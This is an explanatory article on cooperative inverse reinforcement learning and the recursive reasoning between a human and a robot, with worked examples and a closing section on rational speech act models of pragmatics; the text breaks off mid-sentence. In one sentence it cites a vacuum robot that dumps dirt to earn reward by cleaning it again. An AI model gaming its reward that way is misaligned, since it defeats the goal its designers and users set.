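# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and its recursive reasoning problem

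## What is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and where does its recursion come from?

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a person and a robot who work towards the same goal when only the person knows what it is. The robot must infer the goal from what the person does. "Robot" here means any artificial agent, including software. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model, which later authors often call an assistance game. Its main difficulty is recursion, because the person's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the robot's best interpretation depends on why the person chose that action.

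### Rewards, policies and beliefs

CIRL builds on the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts in steps. At each step, the world is in some state and the agent picks an action. The agent receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation the agent can face. The best policy earns the highest expected sum of rewards, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less.

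A belief is a probability distribution over something the agent cannot see. Bayes' rule updates it by multiplying the old probability of each possibility by the probability of the new observation if that possibility were true, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one. Suppose a cook makes soup and sandwiches equally often, and reaches for the tomatoes first on 80 per cent of soup days and 20 per cent of sandwich days. An observer who sees her reach for the tomatoes first should raise the probability of soup from 50 to 80 per cent. To do this, the observer needs a model of how the cook chooses, which supplies the 80 and 20 per cent figures, and most of the difficulty in CIRL comes from that model.

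### Learning a reward by watching

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses ordinary planning, which starts from a reward function and works out behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They also identified its chief weakness, which they called degeneracy, that many reward functions fit the same behaviour equally well. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, fits any behaviour. IRL is useful for tasks such as driving, the example in Pieter Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where a designer would struggle to write down how speed, safety and comfort trade off but can easily find someone who drives well.

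IRL also rests on two assumptions that often go unstated. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes both: the robot is a passive observer, and the human acts as an expert in isolation, ignoring the robot's need to learn. The second assumption is reasonable when a robot studies recordings of strangers driving, but much less so when a person is standing next to the robot and wants its help.

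Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell came to IRL through what they called the value alignment problem, which is how to give a machine objectives that match those of the people around it. In one of their examples, a vacuum robot earns reward for each bit of dirt it cleans up, so its optimal policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again. They found two flaws in the seemingly obvious remedy of having the robot learn the reward from people. The first is that the robot would adopt the human's reward as its own, so a robot that watches people in the morning would learn to want coffee for itself. This is easily fixed by giving the robot the objective of maximising the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. Learning that someone wants coffee would then lead it to fetch that person a cup.

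IRL's other flaw is that it leaves no room for active teaching, because it assumes that an expert performs the task while the robot silently observes. Watching someone make coffee efficiently is a poor way for a robot to learn to make it. A better teacher would explain the steps, show where the spare beans are, and warn about leaving the pot on the hot plate, while the robot could ask about an unfamiliar button or try making coffee itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore proposed defining value alignment as a cooperative, interactive process in which the human and the robot both act to maximize the human's reward.

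According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report on an interview Russell gave that autumn, he regrets having introduced the term "alignment" in 2014 because people take it to mean machines that know exactly what we want, which he considers unattainable. The 2016 model does not require such a machine, because its robot starts out uncertain about the goal and may remain so.

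### The game

A CIRL game has the following parts:

- S, the set of states the world can be in;
- A<sup>H</sup> and A<sup>R</sup>, the actions open to the human and to the robot;
- T, the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- Θ, the set of possible goal parameters, one of which, θ, holds for the whole game;
- R, the shared reward function, which depends on the state, both actions and θ;
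- P<sub>0</sub>, the prior, a probability distribution over the starting state and θ;
- γ, the discount factor, between 0 and 1.

The game begins by drawing the starting state and θ at random from P<sub>0</sub>. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, and then see each other's action. Both know P<sub>0</sub>, so the human knows what the robot believes about the goal before the first move. Both receive the same reward, but the robot's policy can depend only on the history of states and actions, because seeing the rewards could reveal θ. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected discounted reward.

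Malik and colleagues illustrate the game with a kitchen. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomatoes), and cannot tell the robot which. At each step, the human and the robot each prepare one unit of an ingredient or nothing. Both receive a reward of 1 if they finish the right meal and 0 otherwise. Here Θ has two members, but it can be far larger, and θ can encode almost any task. For example, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, suggest that θ could be a set of test cases that a piece of software should pass.

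The definition of CIRL doesn't require the human to teach or the robot to learn. They do so when it increases their shared reward, because a robot that knows the recipe is more useful in the kitchen. This separates CIRL from an earlier model by Alan Fern and colleagues, the hidden-goal Markov decision process, in which an assistant also helps someone whose goal it cannot see. Fern and colleagues treated the person as part of the environment, so the person in their model has no reason to teach the assistant.

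Papers differ in the order of moves. In the 2016 version, both players choose at once. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) lets the human see the robot's action before choosing her own. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) has the human move first and the robot respond. The order determines whether the robot can use the human's latest action immediately or only at the next step.

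### Where the regress starts

Suppose the human in the kitchen starts by preparing bread. Both recipes need bread, so the robot learns little if it assumes she is just cooking. But she might have considered what the robot would learn from her choice. If she wanted soup, she could have made that clear by starting with tomatoes, which only the soup contains. She didn't, so the robot might infer that she wants a sandwich. That inference holds only if she expected the robot to read tomatoes as a signal, and whether she expected that depends on what she thinks the robot believes about her.

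The robot needs a belief about θ to choose its action. The human's reward depends on that action, so she needs a belief about the robot's belief. Her choice reflects her estimate of the robot's belief, so the robot needs a belief about that estimate to interpret her choice, and she has to allow for this in turn. Fisac and colleagues describe the result as an infinite hierarchy of beliefs, and note that games in which the players hold different information generally produce one, even games with a single move.

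The problem dates back to at least 1967, when John Harsanyi, who worked out how to analyse games whose players lack information about each other, wrote of an "infinite regress of reciprocal expectations". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) quotes the phrase.

In a CIRL game, the recursion arises between the players' policies. The players share a prior and see each other's actions, so once the human's policy is fixed, either of them can calculate the robot's belief at any moment. But as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out, how an action changes the robot's belief depends on the human's entire policy, including what she would have done had she wanted something else, and her best policy depends in turn on how the belief will change. Malik and colleagues make the same point from the robot's side. If the human considers only the state and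 her goal, the robot can treat her as part of the environment. It then faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for one agent that cannot see the full state. If she plans around the robot's belief, that environment changes whenever the robot changes its plan.

### A noisy human

A robot cannot start anywhere on this circle without some model of how people choose. Perfect optimality makes a poor one, because a single slip would rule out the true goal for good. The usual substitute is the Boltzmann-rational human, who picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

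P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a; θ))

Q is the total reward she can expect after taking action a in state s. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably she chooses better actions.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement and must infer from one demonstration whether it may also walk on the grass. Suppose a permitted route is worth 1 and a forbidden one 0. If the grass is forbidden, a human with β = 0 still walks on it half the time, but she keeps to the pavement 73 per cent of the time with β = 1, 88 per cent with β = 2, and over 99 per cent with β = 5. If the grass is allowed, both routes are worth the same, so she takes each half the time, whatever the value of β.

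The Boltzmann rule is an instance of a choice axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives it differently, by assuming that a person settles for a reward within some margin of the best. Of all the probability distributions that meet her standard, the Boltzmann distribution adds the fewest further assumptions. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the rule remains the standard model of human choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training language models on people's judgements of their outputs.

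This model of human choice has known defects. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that people fail in systematic ways that random noise around the best action cannot capture. The model's predictions also depend on how the actions are listed. If the modeller lists two equally good pavement routes instead of one, the model predicts that a human who may use the grass will take it a third of the time instead of half, though nothing about the lawn has changed. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid this by merging actions that have equivalent effects.

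### The ladder

One way to handle the circle is to cut it at a human who does not think about the robot at all, and build up from her. Milli and Dragan name four agents:

- The literal human, H0, acts for the goal without considering what the robot will learn.
- The literal robot, R0, infers the goal on the assumption that the human is H0. This is IRL.
- The pedagogic human, H1, chooses her actions partly for what R0 will infer from them.
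- The pragmatic robot, R1, infers the goal on the assumption that the human is H1.

Each robot plays a best response to the human it assumes, which is the policy that earns the most reward when paired with hers. The number in the label is the recursion depth, which counts how many times an agent's model of its partner contains a further model of the agent itself. R0 assumes a human who does not model the robot, so its depth is zero. R1 assumes a human who models R0, so its depth is one.

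In the lawn example, a walk on the pavement means something different at each level. Suppose the robot initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the grass is allowed, and H0 is perfectly rational, so she never steps on forbidden grass. Milli and Dragan give a rule for H1: she picks each demonstration with probability proportional to the probability R0 would assign to the truth after seeing it. In this example, the rule gives the following results.

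| Agent | Route if the grass is allowed | Belief that the grass is allowed, after seeing a walk on the pavement |
|---|---|---|
| H0 | grass 1/2, pavement 1/2 | |
| R0 | | 1/3 |
| H1 | grass 3/4, pavement 1/4 | |
| R1 | | 1/5 |

R1 draws the stronger conclusion because H1 would probably have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed, if it had been. In the next round, H2 takes the grass five times in six when it is allowed, so seeing her on the pavement lowers R2's belief that it is allowed to 1/7. Further rounds lower the belief to 1/9, 1/11 and so on towards zero. If H1 played a full best response, the belief would reach zero in one step, because she would always use the grass when she could, and a walk on the pavement would prove that it was forbidden.

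H1 in this example cares only about being understood, whereas the human in a CIRL game cares about the reward, a difference Fisac and colleagues stress. She teaches the robot only when its knowing more would help with the task. An H1 in the kitchen would not use a turn to send a clear signal if the robot was going to do the right thing anyway.

The labels vary between papers. Milli and Dragan call R1 the pedagogic robot. The term "pragmatic" comes from Fisac and colleagues, who borrowed it from the study of language, where a pragmatic listener considers why a speaker chose these words over others. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac number the same four agents H0, R1, H2 and R3, adding one at each switch between human and robot, so their R1 is the literal robot. In *NestRL* (2026), which is about robots and people who adapt to each other, a level-2 robot reasons about a level-1 human who adapts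 to level-0 behaviour.

### Whether the regress ends, and whether anyone can compute the end

Even if the regress has a well-defined end, a computer may not be able to find it. Game theorists have known for decades how to represent infinite hierarchies of beliefs in general. Harsanyi gave each player a "type", a label for everything the player privately knows, and let each type fix a belief about the other players' types. A compact table of types and beliefs then determines the whole infinite hierarchy. Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, proved that the infinite hierarchies fit inside an ordinary game of this kind, and that a game with finitely many states can approximate it.

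A CIRL game is an easy case by that standard, since θ is the only private information and the prior is common. Each player's best policy still depends on the other's, but the two share a reward, so when they use the pair of policies that earns the most, neither can gain by changing policy alone. Each policy is then a best response to the other, and further reasoning about the partner gives neither player a reason to change. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this pair is the best the two can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human sees θ. Several pairs may tie for best, and a human and a robot who choose different ones can do badly together.

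Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that finding such a pair reduces to solving a POMDP, which is easier than the general two-agent problem but still hard. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues studied a version of the game in which the human and robot interact repeatedly and the goal may change each time. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), they proved that no efficient learning algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of the reward of the best pair of policies in the long run, unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal. This limit applies even when a single planner chooses both policies, so that the human and robot don't have to guess at each other's reasoning.

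## Why should the human not simply act as an expert?

If a person knows that an IRL robot treats her as an expert working alone, and she wants the robot to do well later, she can have a good reason to do the task less well herself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this with a small example about office supplies, then measured the effect in a simulated navigation task. In terms of the ladder, they started from the literal human H0 and the literal robot R0 and worked out what H1 should do.

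### A lesson followed by a job

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" studies apprenticeship learning, in which a robot watches someone do a task and later does it alone. The paper models this as a CIRL game with a learning phase, in which the human and the robot take turns, and a deployment phase, in which only the robot acts. If the human maximizes her immediate reward on each of her turns, which the paper calls "demonstration by expert," the robot's best response is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

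Once deployment starts, the human no longer acts and the robot cannot see its rewards, so its belief about θ stays fixed and it gains nothing by experimenting. A plan's expected reward is the average of what it would earn under each possible θ, weighted by probability, and this equals what it would earn under the weighted average of the reward functions. The robot's best policy is therefore the one that is optimal for that average reward function. This is Theorem 2 of the 2016 paper, and it extends a theorem from Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). When the reward is linear in θ, as in both tasks below, the robot can act as if θ equalled the mean of its belief. For example, it will act the same way whether it is certain θ is 0.5 or thinks 0 and 1 are equally likely.

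### Paperclips and staples

The human wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. At the start, θ is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. She goes first and makes two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. Because the robot makes so many more items than she does, most of the value depends on what it concludes from her two.

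An expert makes two staples when θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips when it is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, all three choices are worth the same, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume she makes one of each. The IRL robot responds to each choice as follows.

| Human makes | Robot's belief | Robot makes | Total value of both batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | θ is below 0.5, mean 0.25 | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
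| 1 of each | θ is exactly 0.5 | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | θ is above 0.5, mean 0.75 | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

Now suppose that θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1, so a human acting as an expert makes two staples. The robot then makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own output is worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

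The last column of the table gives her best choice for every other θ. Making two staples and making one of each lead to the same total when 92(1 − θ) = 51, so θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, making one of each ties with making two paperclips at θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. Between those values she should make one of each, whereas the expert does so only at 0.5. The value she gives up in her own two items hardly affects this interval. If those items counted for nothing, it would run from 4/9 to 5/9, which is only slightly wider.

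This example proves the paper's Theorem 3, that in some apprenticeship games the human's best response to an IRL robot is not expert demonstration. The theorem does not quantify the benefit of teaching, which is small on average in this example. The human changes her choice for 11 per cent of the possible goals and gains at most 5, so the expected total rises only from 69 to about 69.3.

As in the kitchen example, she teaches only as much as the task requires. Suppose θ is 0.4. If she made one of each, the robot would estimate θ at 0.5, which is closer to the truth than the 0.25 it would infer from two staples. But she makes two staples, because she wants the robot to make 90 staples, which are worth 54 to her, rather than the mixed batch, which is worth only 50.

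When she does make one of each, the robot becomes certain that θ is exactly 0.5, though it could be anything from 0.446 to 0.554. The mistake is harmless here because R1, a robot that knew her real policy, would act exactly as R0 does. After seeing one of each, R1 would still have a mean of 0.5 for θ. After two staples, its mean would be 0.22 instead of 0.25, but 90 staples would still be the best response. The two players' policies are therefore already best responses to each other, though this is not guaranteed in larger games.

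### Instructive demonstrations

The office game is small enough to solve by checking every option. For larger tasks, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised an approximation that works when the reward is a weighted sum of features, with θ as the weights. In their navigation task, the robot moves around a grid, and each feature measures how close it is to a particular point. The robot is rewarded for being near points with positive weights and penalized for being near those with negative weights.

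A path's feature counts are the sums of its features over all steps, and its total reward is the sum of those counts weighted by θ. Two policies with the same expected feature counts therefore earn the same expected reward, whatever θ is. An IRL robot can aim for the counts it saw in the demonstration without determining θ. A human who wants to teach the robot should then demonstrate the counts it ought to aim for.

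Her procedure has two steps. She works out φ<sub>θ</sub>, the feature counts that the robot would expect on average from a demonstrator with the true θ. Then she picks the path τ, with feature counts φ(τ), that maximizes

φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φ<sub>θ</sub> − φ(τ)‖²

The first term is the reward she earns while demonstrating. The second is a penalty, weighted by η, for the squared distance between her path's counts and the target. When η = 0, she acts as an expert. Ideally the penalty would be the robot's regret, the reward it loses by acting on its inferred θ instead of the true one. Regret takes a lot of computation, so the formula uses the squared distance instead.

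The target is an average over many possible paths, and she must match it with a single path. Suppose the grid has a high peak of reward and a slightly lower one elsewhere. An expert goes straight to the high peak and stays there, so the robot learns where the best spot is and little else. A noisier demonstrator would sometimes end up at the lower peak, so the average counts reflect both. The path that comes closest to that average visits both peaks, and a robot that sees it infers a much more accurate map of the rewards.

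To measure the benefit, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a simulated human steer from the middle of the grid for the first half of the time, and then the robot took over. The robot used maximum-entropy IRL, which applies the Boltzmann rule to whole paths. They sampled 500 sets of weights, each weight between −1 and 1, for tasks with 3 features and with 10. For each set, they compared how well the robot performed after an expert demonstration and after an instructive one.

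| Measure (lower is better) | 3 features, expert | 3 features, instructive | 10 features, expert | 10 features, instructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| KL divergence | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Reward distance | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here it compares the paths a noisy expert would take under the inferred reward with those she would take under the true one. Reward distance compares the two reward functions directly.

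The instructive demonstrations did better on every measure. They cut regret by 98 per cent with 3 features and by 73 per cent with 10, where a single path has to convey much more. With 10 features the robot's estimate of the reward was still poor, since the reward distance fell by only 13 per cent. This did less harm than one might expect, because an estimate can be far from the true reward and still give the best policy, as it does when every reward is doubled.

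### How good a demonstrator should the robot expect?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also varied β, the coefficient in the robot's model of the human that sets how optimal the robot expects her to be. The instructive demonstrations led to the lowest regret when β was intermediate.

A robot with β = 0 considers every path equally likely whatever θ is, so Bayes' rule leaves its belief about θ unchanged after any demonstration. A robot with a very high β expects the human to act almost perfectly. If many values of θ share the same best path, that path fits all of them equally well, and the human cannot show the robot which one is true. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling.

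In the office game, a perfect expert makes two staples whether θ is 0.1 or 0.4, so a robot that expects perfection cannot tell these goals apart. With an intermediate value such as β = 2, the Boltzmann rule gives two staples a probability of 80 per cent if θ is 0.1 but only 47 per cent if it is 0.4, because the alternatives are then nearly as good. The probability of making one of each rises from 16 to 32 per cent. The robot can therefore learn something from the human's choice about how strongly she prefers staples, and she can take advantage of that.

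A related effect appears when the human's behaviour really is noisy and the robot models the noise correctly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, proved that in some problems with only two actions, a perfectly rational policy reveals nothing about the reward while a Boltzmann-rational policy reveals it completely. This can happen when one action is better under every θ, but by a margin that differs for each θ. A rational person always takes the better action, whereas a Boltzmann-rational person takes it more often when the margin is wider. An observer who knows how often she takes it can therefore work out θ, though a single choice would reveal much less.

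They found the same pattern in a driving simulation with short-sighted drivers. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars regardless of how much she valued speed, so the robot learned almost nothing from her behaviour about which of four reward functions she had. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if she valued speed enough, and watching her removed about half of the robot's uncertainty.

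In both cases the robot had a correct model of how the human behaves. When Chan and colleagues had the robot assume a Boltzmann-rational human but gave the simulated human a different bias, the robot's inferences were sometimes worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its prior.

### Real teachers

The robot in the navigation experiment also had the wrong model of the human, since it assumed she was acting as an expert when she was teaching. It still did well because she chose her departures from expert behaviour to suit that particular robot. She could do this because she was a program with an exact model of how the robot learned, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had tuned η for her in advance.

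A person would have to guess much of this. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, notes that people could find it easier to demonstrate a task near-optimally than to teach it optimally, because optimal teaching requires them to think about how the robot learns as well as about the task. People do seem to manage some of this. *Showing versus Doing*, by Ho, Littman and colleagues, found that participants changed their demonstrations when teaching and that standard IRL algorithms benefited.

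Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly, even if this somewhat reduces the reward. A robot that assumes its users act as experts gives them a reason not to, and wrong assumptions about users are a well-known source of software bugs.

A designer who takes this advice would replace R0 with R1, a robot that expects to be taught. On the grid, R0 treats the human's trip to the lower peak as noisy expert behaviour, whereas R1 would consider that she may have gone there to show it something. But she planned that trip for R0, and her best demonstration for R1 may be different. The 2016 calculation stops after the human's best response, before the robot has revised its model of her. Finding two policies that are best responses to each other requires solving for an equilibrium, and Hadfield-Menell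 and colleagues left open how a human and a robot who choose their policies independently would reach one.

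## How does a pragmatic listener reason about a speaker, and where does that recursion end?

Linguists and psychologists study the same recursion in a simpler setting, where a speaker picks one word and a listener guesses what she meant. Because the game ends with that guess, the whole recursion fits in a small table of words and meanings, and researchers have worked out where it leads.

The idea comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who in the 1970s treated talking as a kind of rational action. He argued that listeners work out what a speaker means by assuming that the speaker is trying to help. On hearing that some students passed an exam, most people conclude that some failed, because a helpful speaker who knew that everyone had passed would have said so. Grice expressed this as a set of maxims, which are hard to turn into numerical predictions. *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language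 Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) offered a probabilistic model instead, now called the rational speech act (RSA) model.

### Three equations

An RSA model has a set of meanings m, a prior probability P(m) for each meaning, a set of words u, and a lexicon l(m, u), which is 1 if the word is true of the meaning and 0 if it isn't. The standard version, which Goodman and Frank (2016) set out in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, has three agents:

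- Literal listener: L<sub>0</sub>(m | u) ∝ l(m, u) · P(m)
- Speaker: S<sub>1</sub>(u | m) ∝ exp(α · [log L<sub>0</sub>(m | u) − C(u)])
- Pragmatic listener: L<sub>1</sub>(m | u) ∝ S<sub>1</sub>(u | m) · P(m)

The literal listener rules out every meaning that the word doesn't fit and keeps his prior over the rest. The speaker wants him to assign a high probability to the meaning she has in mind. Her utility is the logarithm of that probability minus C(u), a penalty for saying the word. The logarithm is zero when he is certain of the right meaning and becomes more negative as he becomes less sure. She chooses her word by the Boltzmann rule, with α in place of β. The pragmatic listener then infers her meaning by Bayes' rule, using her choice probabilities as the likelihood.

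Because exp(α · log L) equals L<sup>α</sup>, a speaker with no word costs picks each word with probability proportional to L<sup>α</sup>, where L is the probability the listener assigns to the truth after hearing that word. With α = 1, this is Milli and Dragan's rule for the pedagogic human H1. L<sub>0</sub> corresponds to their literal robot R0, and L<sub>1</sub> to their pragmatic robot R1. But their hierarchy starts one agent earlier, with a literal human whose behaviour R0 learns to interpret. RSA can start with the listener because words already have conventional meanings. Goodman and Frank start with a literal listener "to avoid an infinite recursion" and to bring those meanings into the model.

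The equations allow the recursion to continue past L<sub>1</sub>. Replacing L<sub>0</sub> with L<sub>1</sub> gives a second speaker, S<sub>2</sub>, who gives a second pragmatic listener, L<sub>2</sub>, and so on. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) calls the version with only three layers "Vanilla RSA".

Frank and Goodman tested that version by showing people three simple objects and asking them to bet on which one a speaker meant by a word such as "blue". To measure the prior, meaning how likely the speaker was to refer to each object before the word was taken into account, a separate group made the same bets after being told only that the speaker had used a word unfamiliar to them. The prior alone hardly correlated with the listeners' bets (0.19), but the model, which combined it with the speaker's rule, reached 0.99. Some of that fit came from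 easy cases where the model predicted that people would bet everything or nothing on an object. Without those cases, the correlation was 0.87.

### Three faces

Suppose the speaker has one of three faces in mind. One has only a mustache, one has glasses and a mustache, and one has a hat and glasses. She can say "hat", "glasses" or "mustache", and she chooses "glasses".

Two of the faces have glasses, one with a hat and the other with a mustache. A speaker who meant the face with the hat could have said "hat", which fits no other face, so "glasses" probably refers to the face with glasses and a mustache. No single word fits only that face, because "glasses" and "mustache" each fit two faces. *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy, 2020) uses these faces to study what happens as the reasoning gets deeper.

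If α = 1, the faces are equally likely and every word has zero cost, each listener step divides each word's row of the table by its sum, so that the word's probabilities across the faces add up to one. Each speaker step then does the same to each face's column.

| Agent | Word | Mustache only | Glasses and mustache | Hat and glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon | hat | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | glasses | 0 | 1 | 1 |
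| | mustache | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| L<sub>0</sub> (divide rows) | hat | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | glasses | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| | mustache | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| S<sub>1</sub> (divide columns) | hat | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| | glasses | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| | mustache | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| L<sub>1</sub> (divide rows) | hat | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | glasses | 0 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| | mustache | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| S<sub>2</sub> (divide columns) | hat | 0 | 0 | 5/7 |
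| | glasses | 0 | 9/14 | 2/7 |
| | mustache | 1 | 5/14 | 0 |
| L<sub>2</sub> (divide rows) | hat | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | glasses | 0 | 9/13 | 4/13 |
| | mustache | 14/19 | 5/19 | 0 |

The steps that matter for "glasses" are these:

- L<sub>0</sub>: the lexicon's "glasses" row holds two ones, which sum to 2, so each face gets 1/2.
- S<sub>1</sub>: the hat-and-glasses column of L<sub>0</sub> holds 1 for "hat" and 1/2 for "glasses". They sum to 3/2, so she says "hat" 2/3 of the time and "glasses" 1/3. The middle column holds 1/2 and 1/2, which already sum to 1.
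- L<sub>1</sub>: the "glasses" row of S<sub>1</sub> holds 1/2 and 1/3, which sum to 5/6. Dividing gives 3/5 and 2/5.
- S<sub>2</sub>: the middle column of L<sub>1</sub> holds 3/5 and 1/3, which sum to 14/15, so "glasses" gets 9/14. The hat-and-glasses column holds 1 and 2/5, which sum to 7/5, so "glasses" gets 2/7.
- L<sub>2</sub>: 9/14 and 4/14 sum to 13/14. Dividing gives 9/13 and 4/13.

The probability that "glasses" means the face with glasses and a mustache therefore rises from 0.50 for L<sub>0</sub> to 0.60 for L<sub>1</sub> and 0.69 for L<sub>2</sub>. The first increase comes only from the argument about the hat. The second also comes from "mustache", which L<sub>1</sub> takes to mean the face with only a mustache two times out of three, so S<sub>2</sub> has more reason to avoid that word when she means the face with both.

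Further listeners reach 0.75, 0.80 and 0.83. L<sub>10</sub> reaches 0.90, and reaching 0.99 takes about a hundred rounds. A less noisy speaker speeds this up. With α = 2, the first three listeners reach 0.50, 0.71 and 0.92.

### A teacher and a learner with no levels

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, wrote down a similar pair of equations for a teacher who picks examples d to convey a concept h:

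- P<sub>teacher</sub>(d | h) ∝ P<sub>learner</sub>(h | d)<sup>α</sup>
- P<sub>learner</sub>(h | d) ∝ P<sub>teacher</sub>(d | h) · P(h)

These look like the RSA equations without costs, but they have no level numbers. The same teacher and the same learner appear in both lines, so the model predicts a pair of policies that satisfies both equations at once. This pair is called a fixed point, because applying the equations again doesn't change it. One way to find it is to guess the teacher's policy, work out the learner's, then work out the teacher's again, and repeat until the policies stop changing. Shafto and colleagues stress that their model describes only the fixed point, not how people reach it. People might reach it through a mental process without explicit recursion.

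A game on a line illustrates the model. With three positions, there are six possible concepts, one for each unbroken segment, and the teacher labels two positions as inside or outside the segment. If the segment covers only position 1, she can identify it by marking 1 as inside and 2 as outside, or by marking both 2 and 3 as outside. Marking 1 as inside and 3 as outside doesn't show whether 2 is in the segment. A teacher who chose at random would use each pair a third of the time. After one round of reasoning with α = 1, she uses the ambiguous pair 20 per cent of the time, and at the fixed point she never uses it.

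But the fixed point doesn't always remove ambiguity. When the segment covers all three positions, the best lesson is to mark both ends as inside. The teacher does this half the time, both after one round and at the fixed point. Otherwise she chooses pairs that would also fit a shorter segment.

In an experiment with rectangles instead of segments, Shafto and colleagues asked 18 students to choose pairs of points that would help someone guess a rectangle. After an adjustment for area, 87 per cent of the points inside the rectangle were in its corners, and 97 per cent of those outside were close to its edge. The model predicts this pattern, but a teacher who reasoned for only one round would also favour such points.

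The equations usually have more than one solution. If two examples each fit both of two concepts, the teacher and learner could use the first example for either concept, as long as they agree. A teacher who picks at random and a learner who learns nothing would also satisfy the equations. CIRL has the same problem when several pairs of policies tie for best. Shafto and colleagues solve it by fixing where the iteration starts, usually with a teacher who samples examples at random. If both players start from the same place, they reach the same solution without discussing it. In RSA, the dictionary provides this shared starting point.

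### What each round of reasoning improves

It seems natural that a speaker and listener who think harder about each other should understand each other better. Several researchers had conjectured that expected utility, the speaker's average utility over all meanings and words, always rises with recursion depth. Zaslavsky and colleagues proved that it can fall. What never falls is the quantity

G = H(U | M) + α · E[log L(m | u) − C(u)]

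The first term is the entropy of the speaker's word choice, or how random her choice is once she has a meaning in mind. It is zero if she always uses the same word for a given meaning and highest if she is equally likely to use any word. High entropy can be interpreted as low effort, since choosing words precisely takes work. The second term is α times expected utility.

The recursion alternates between choosing the speaker who maximizes G for the current listener and the listener who maximizes G for the current speaker. G therefore never decreases, and because it has an upper limit, its value must converge, though possibly only to a local optimum. The listener can't affect the entropy of the speaker's choices, so he can raise G only by raising expected utility. The speaker can also raise G by choosing more randomly, and she will accept a lower expected utility if entropy rises enough to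 make up for it.

Suppose, for example, that there are two meanings and two words, and each word fits its own meaning to degree 0.8 and the other to degree 0.2. The literal listener then gets the intended meaning with probability 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1. Each speaker step raises the odds to the power α, and the listener step leaves them unchanged because these values are symmetric.

| α | L<sub>0</sub> | L<sub>1</sub> | L<sub>2</sub> | L<sub>3</sub> | Limit |
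|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.996 | 0.99998 | 1 |

With α = 0.5, every speaker is noisier than the listener she reasons about, and every listener correctly allows for the extra noise. Between L<sub>1</sub> and L<sub>2</sub>, expected utility falls from −0.637 to −0.678 while the speaker's entropy rises from 0.637 to 0.678. Utility has half the weight of entropy in G, so G increases from 0.318 to 0.339. G ends at 0.347, where the words carry no information.

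The reason that 1 is the turning point also holds for larger tables. If words cost nothing and the listener uses Bayes' rule, G can be rewritten as

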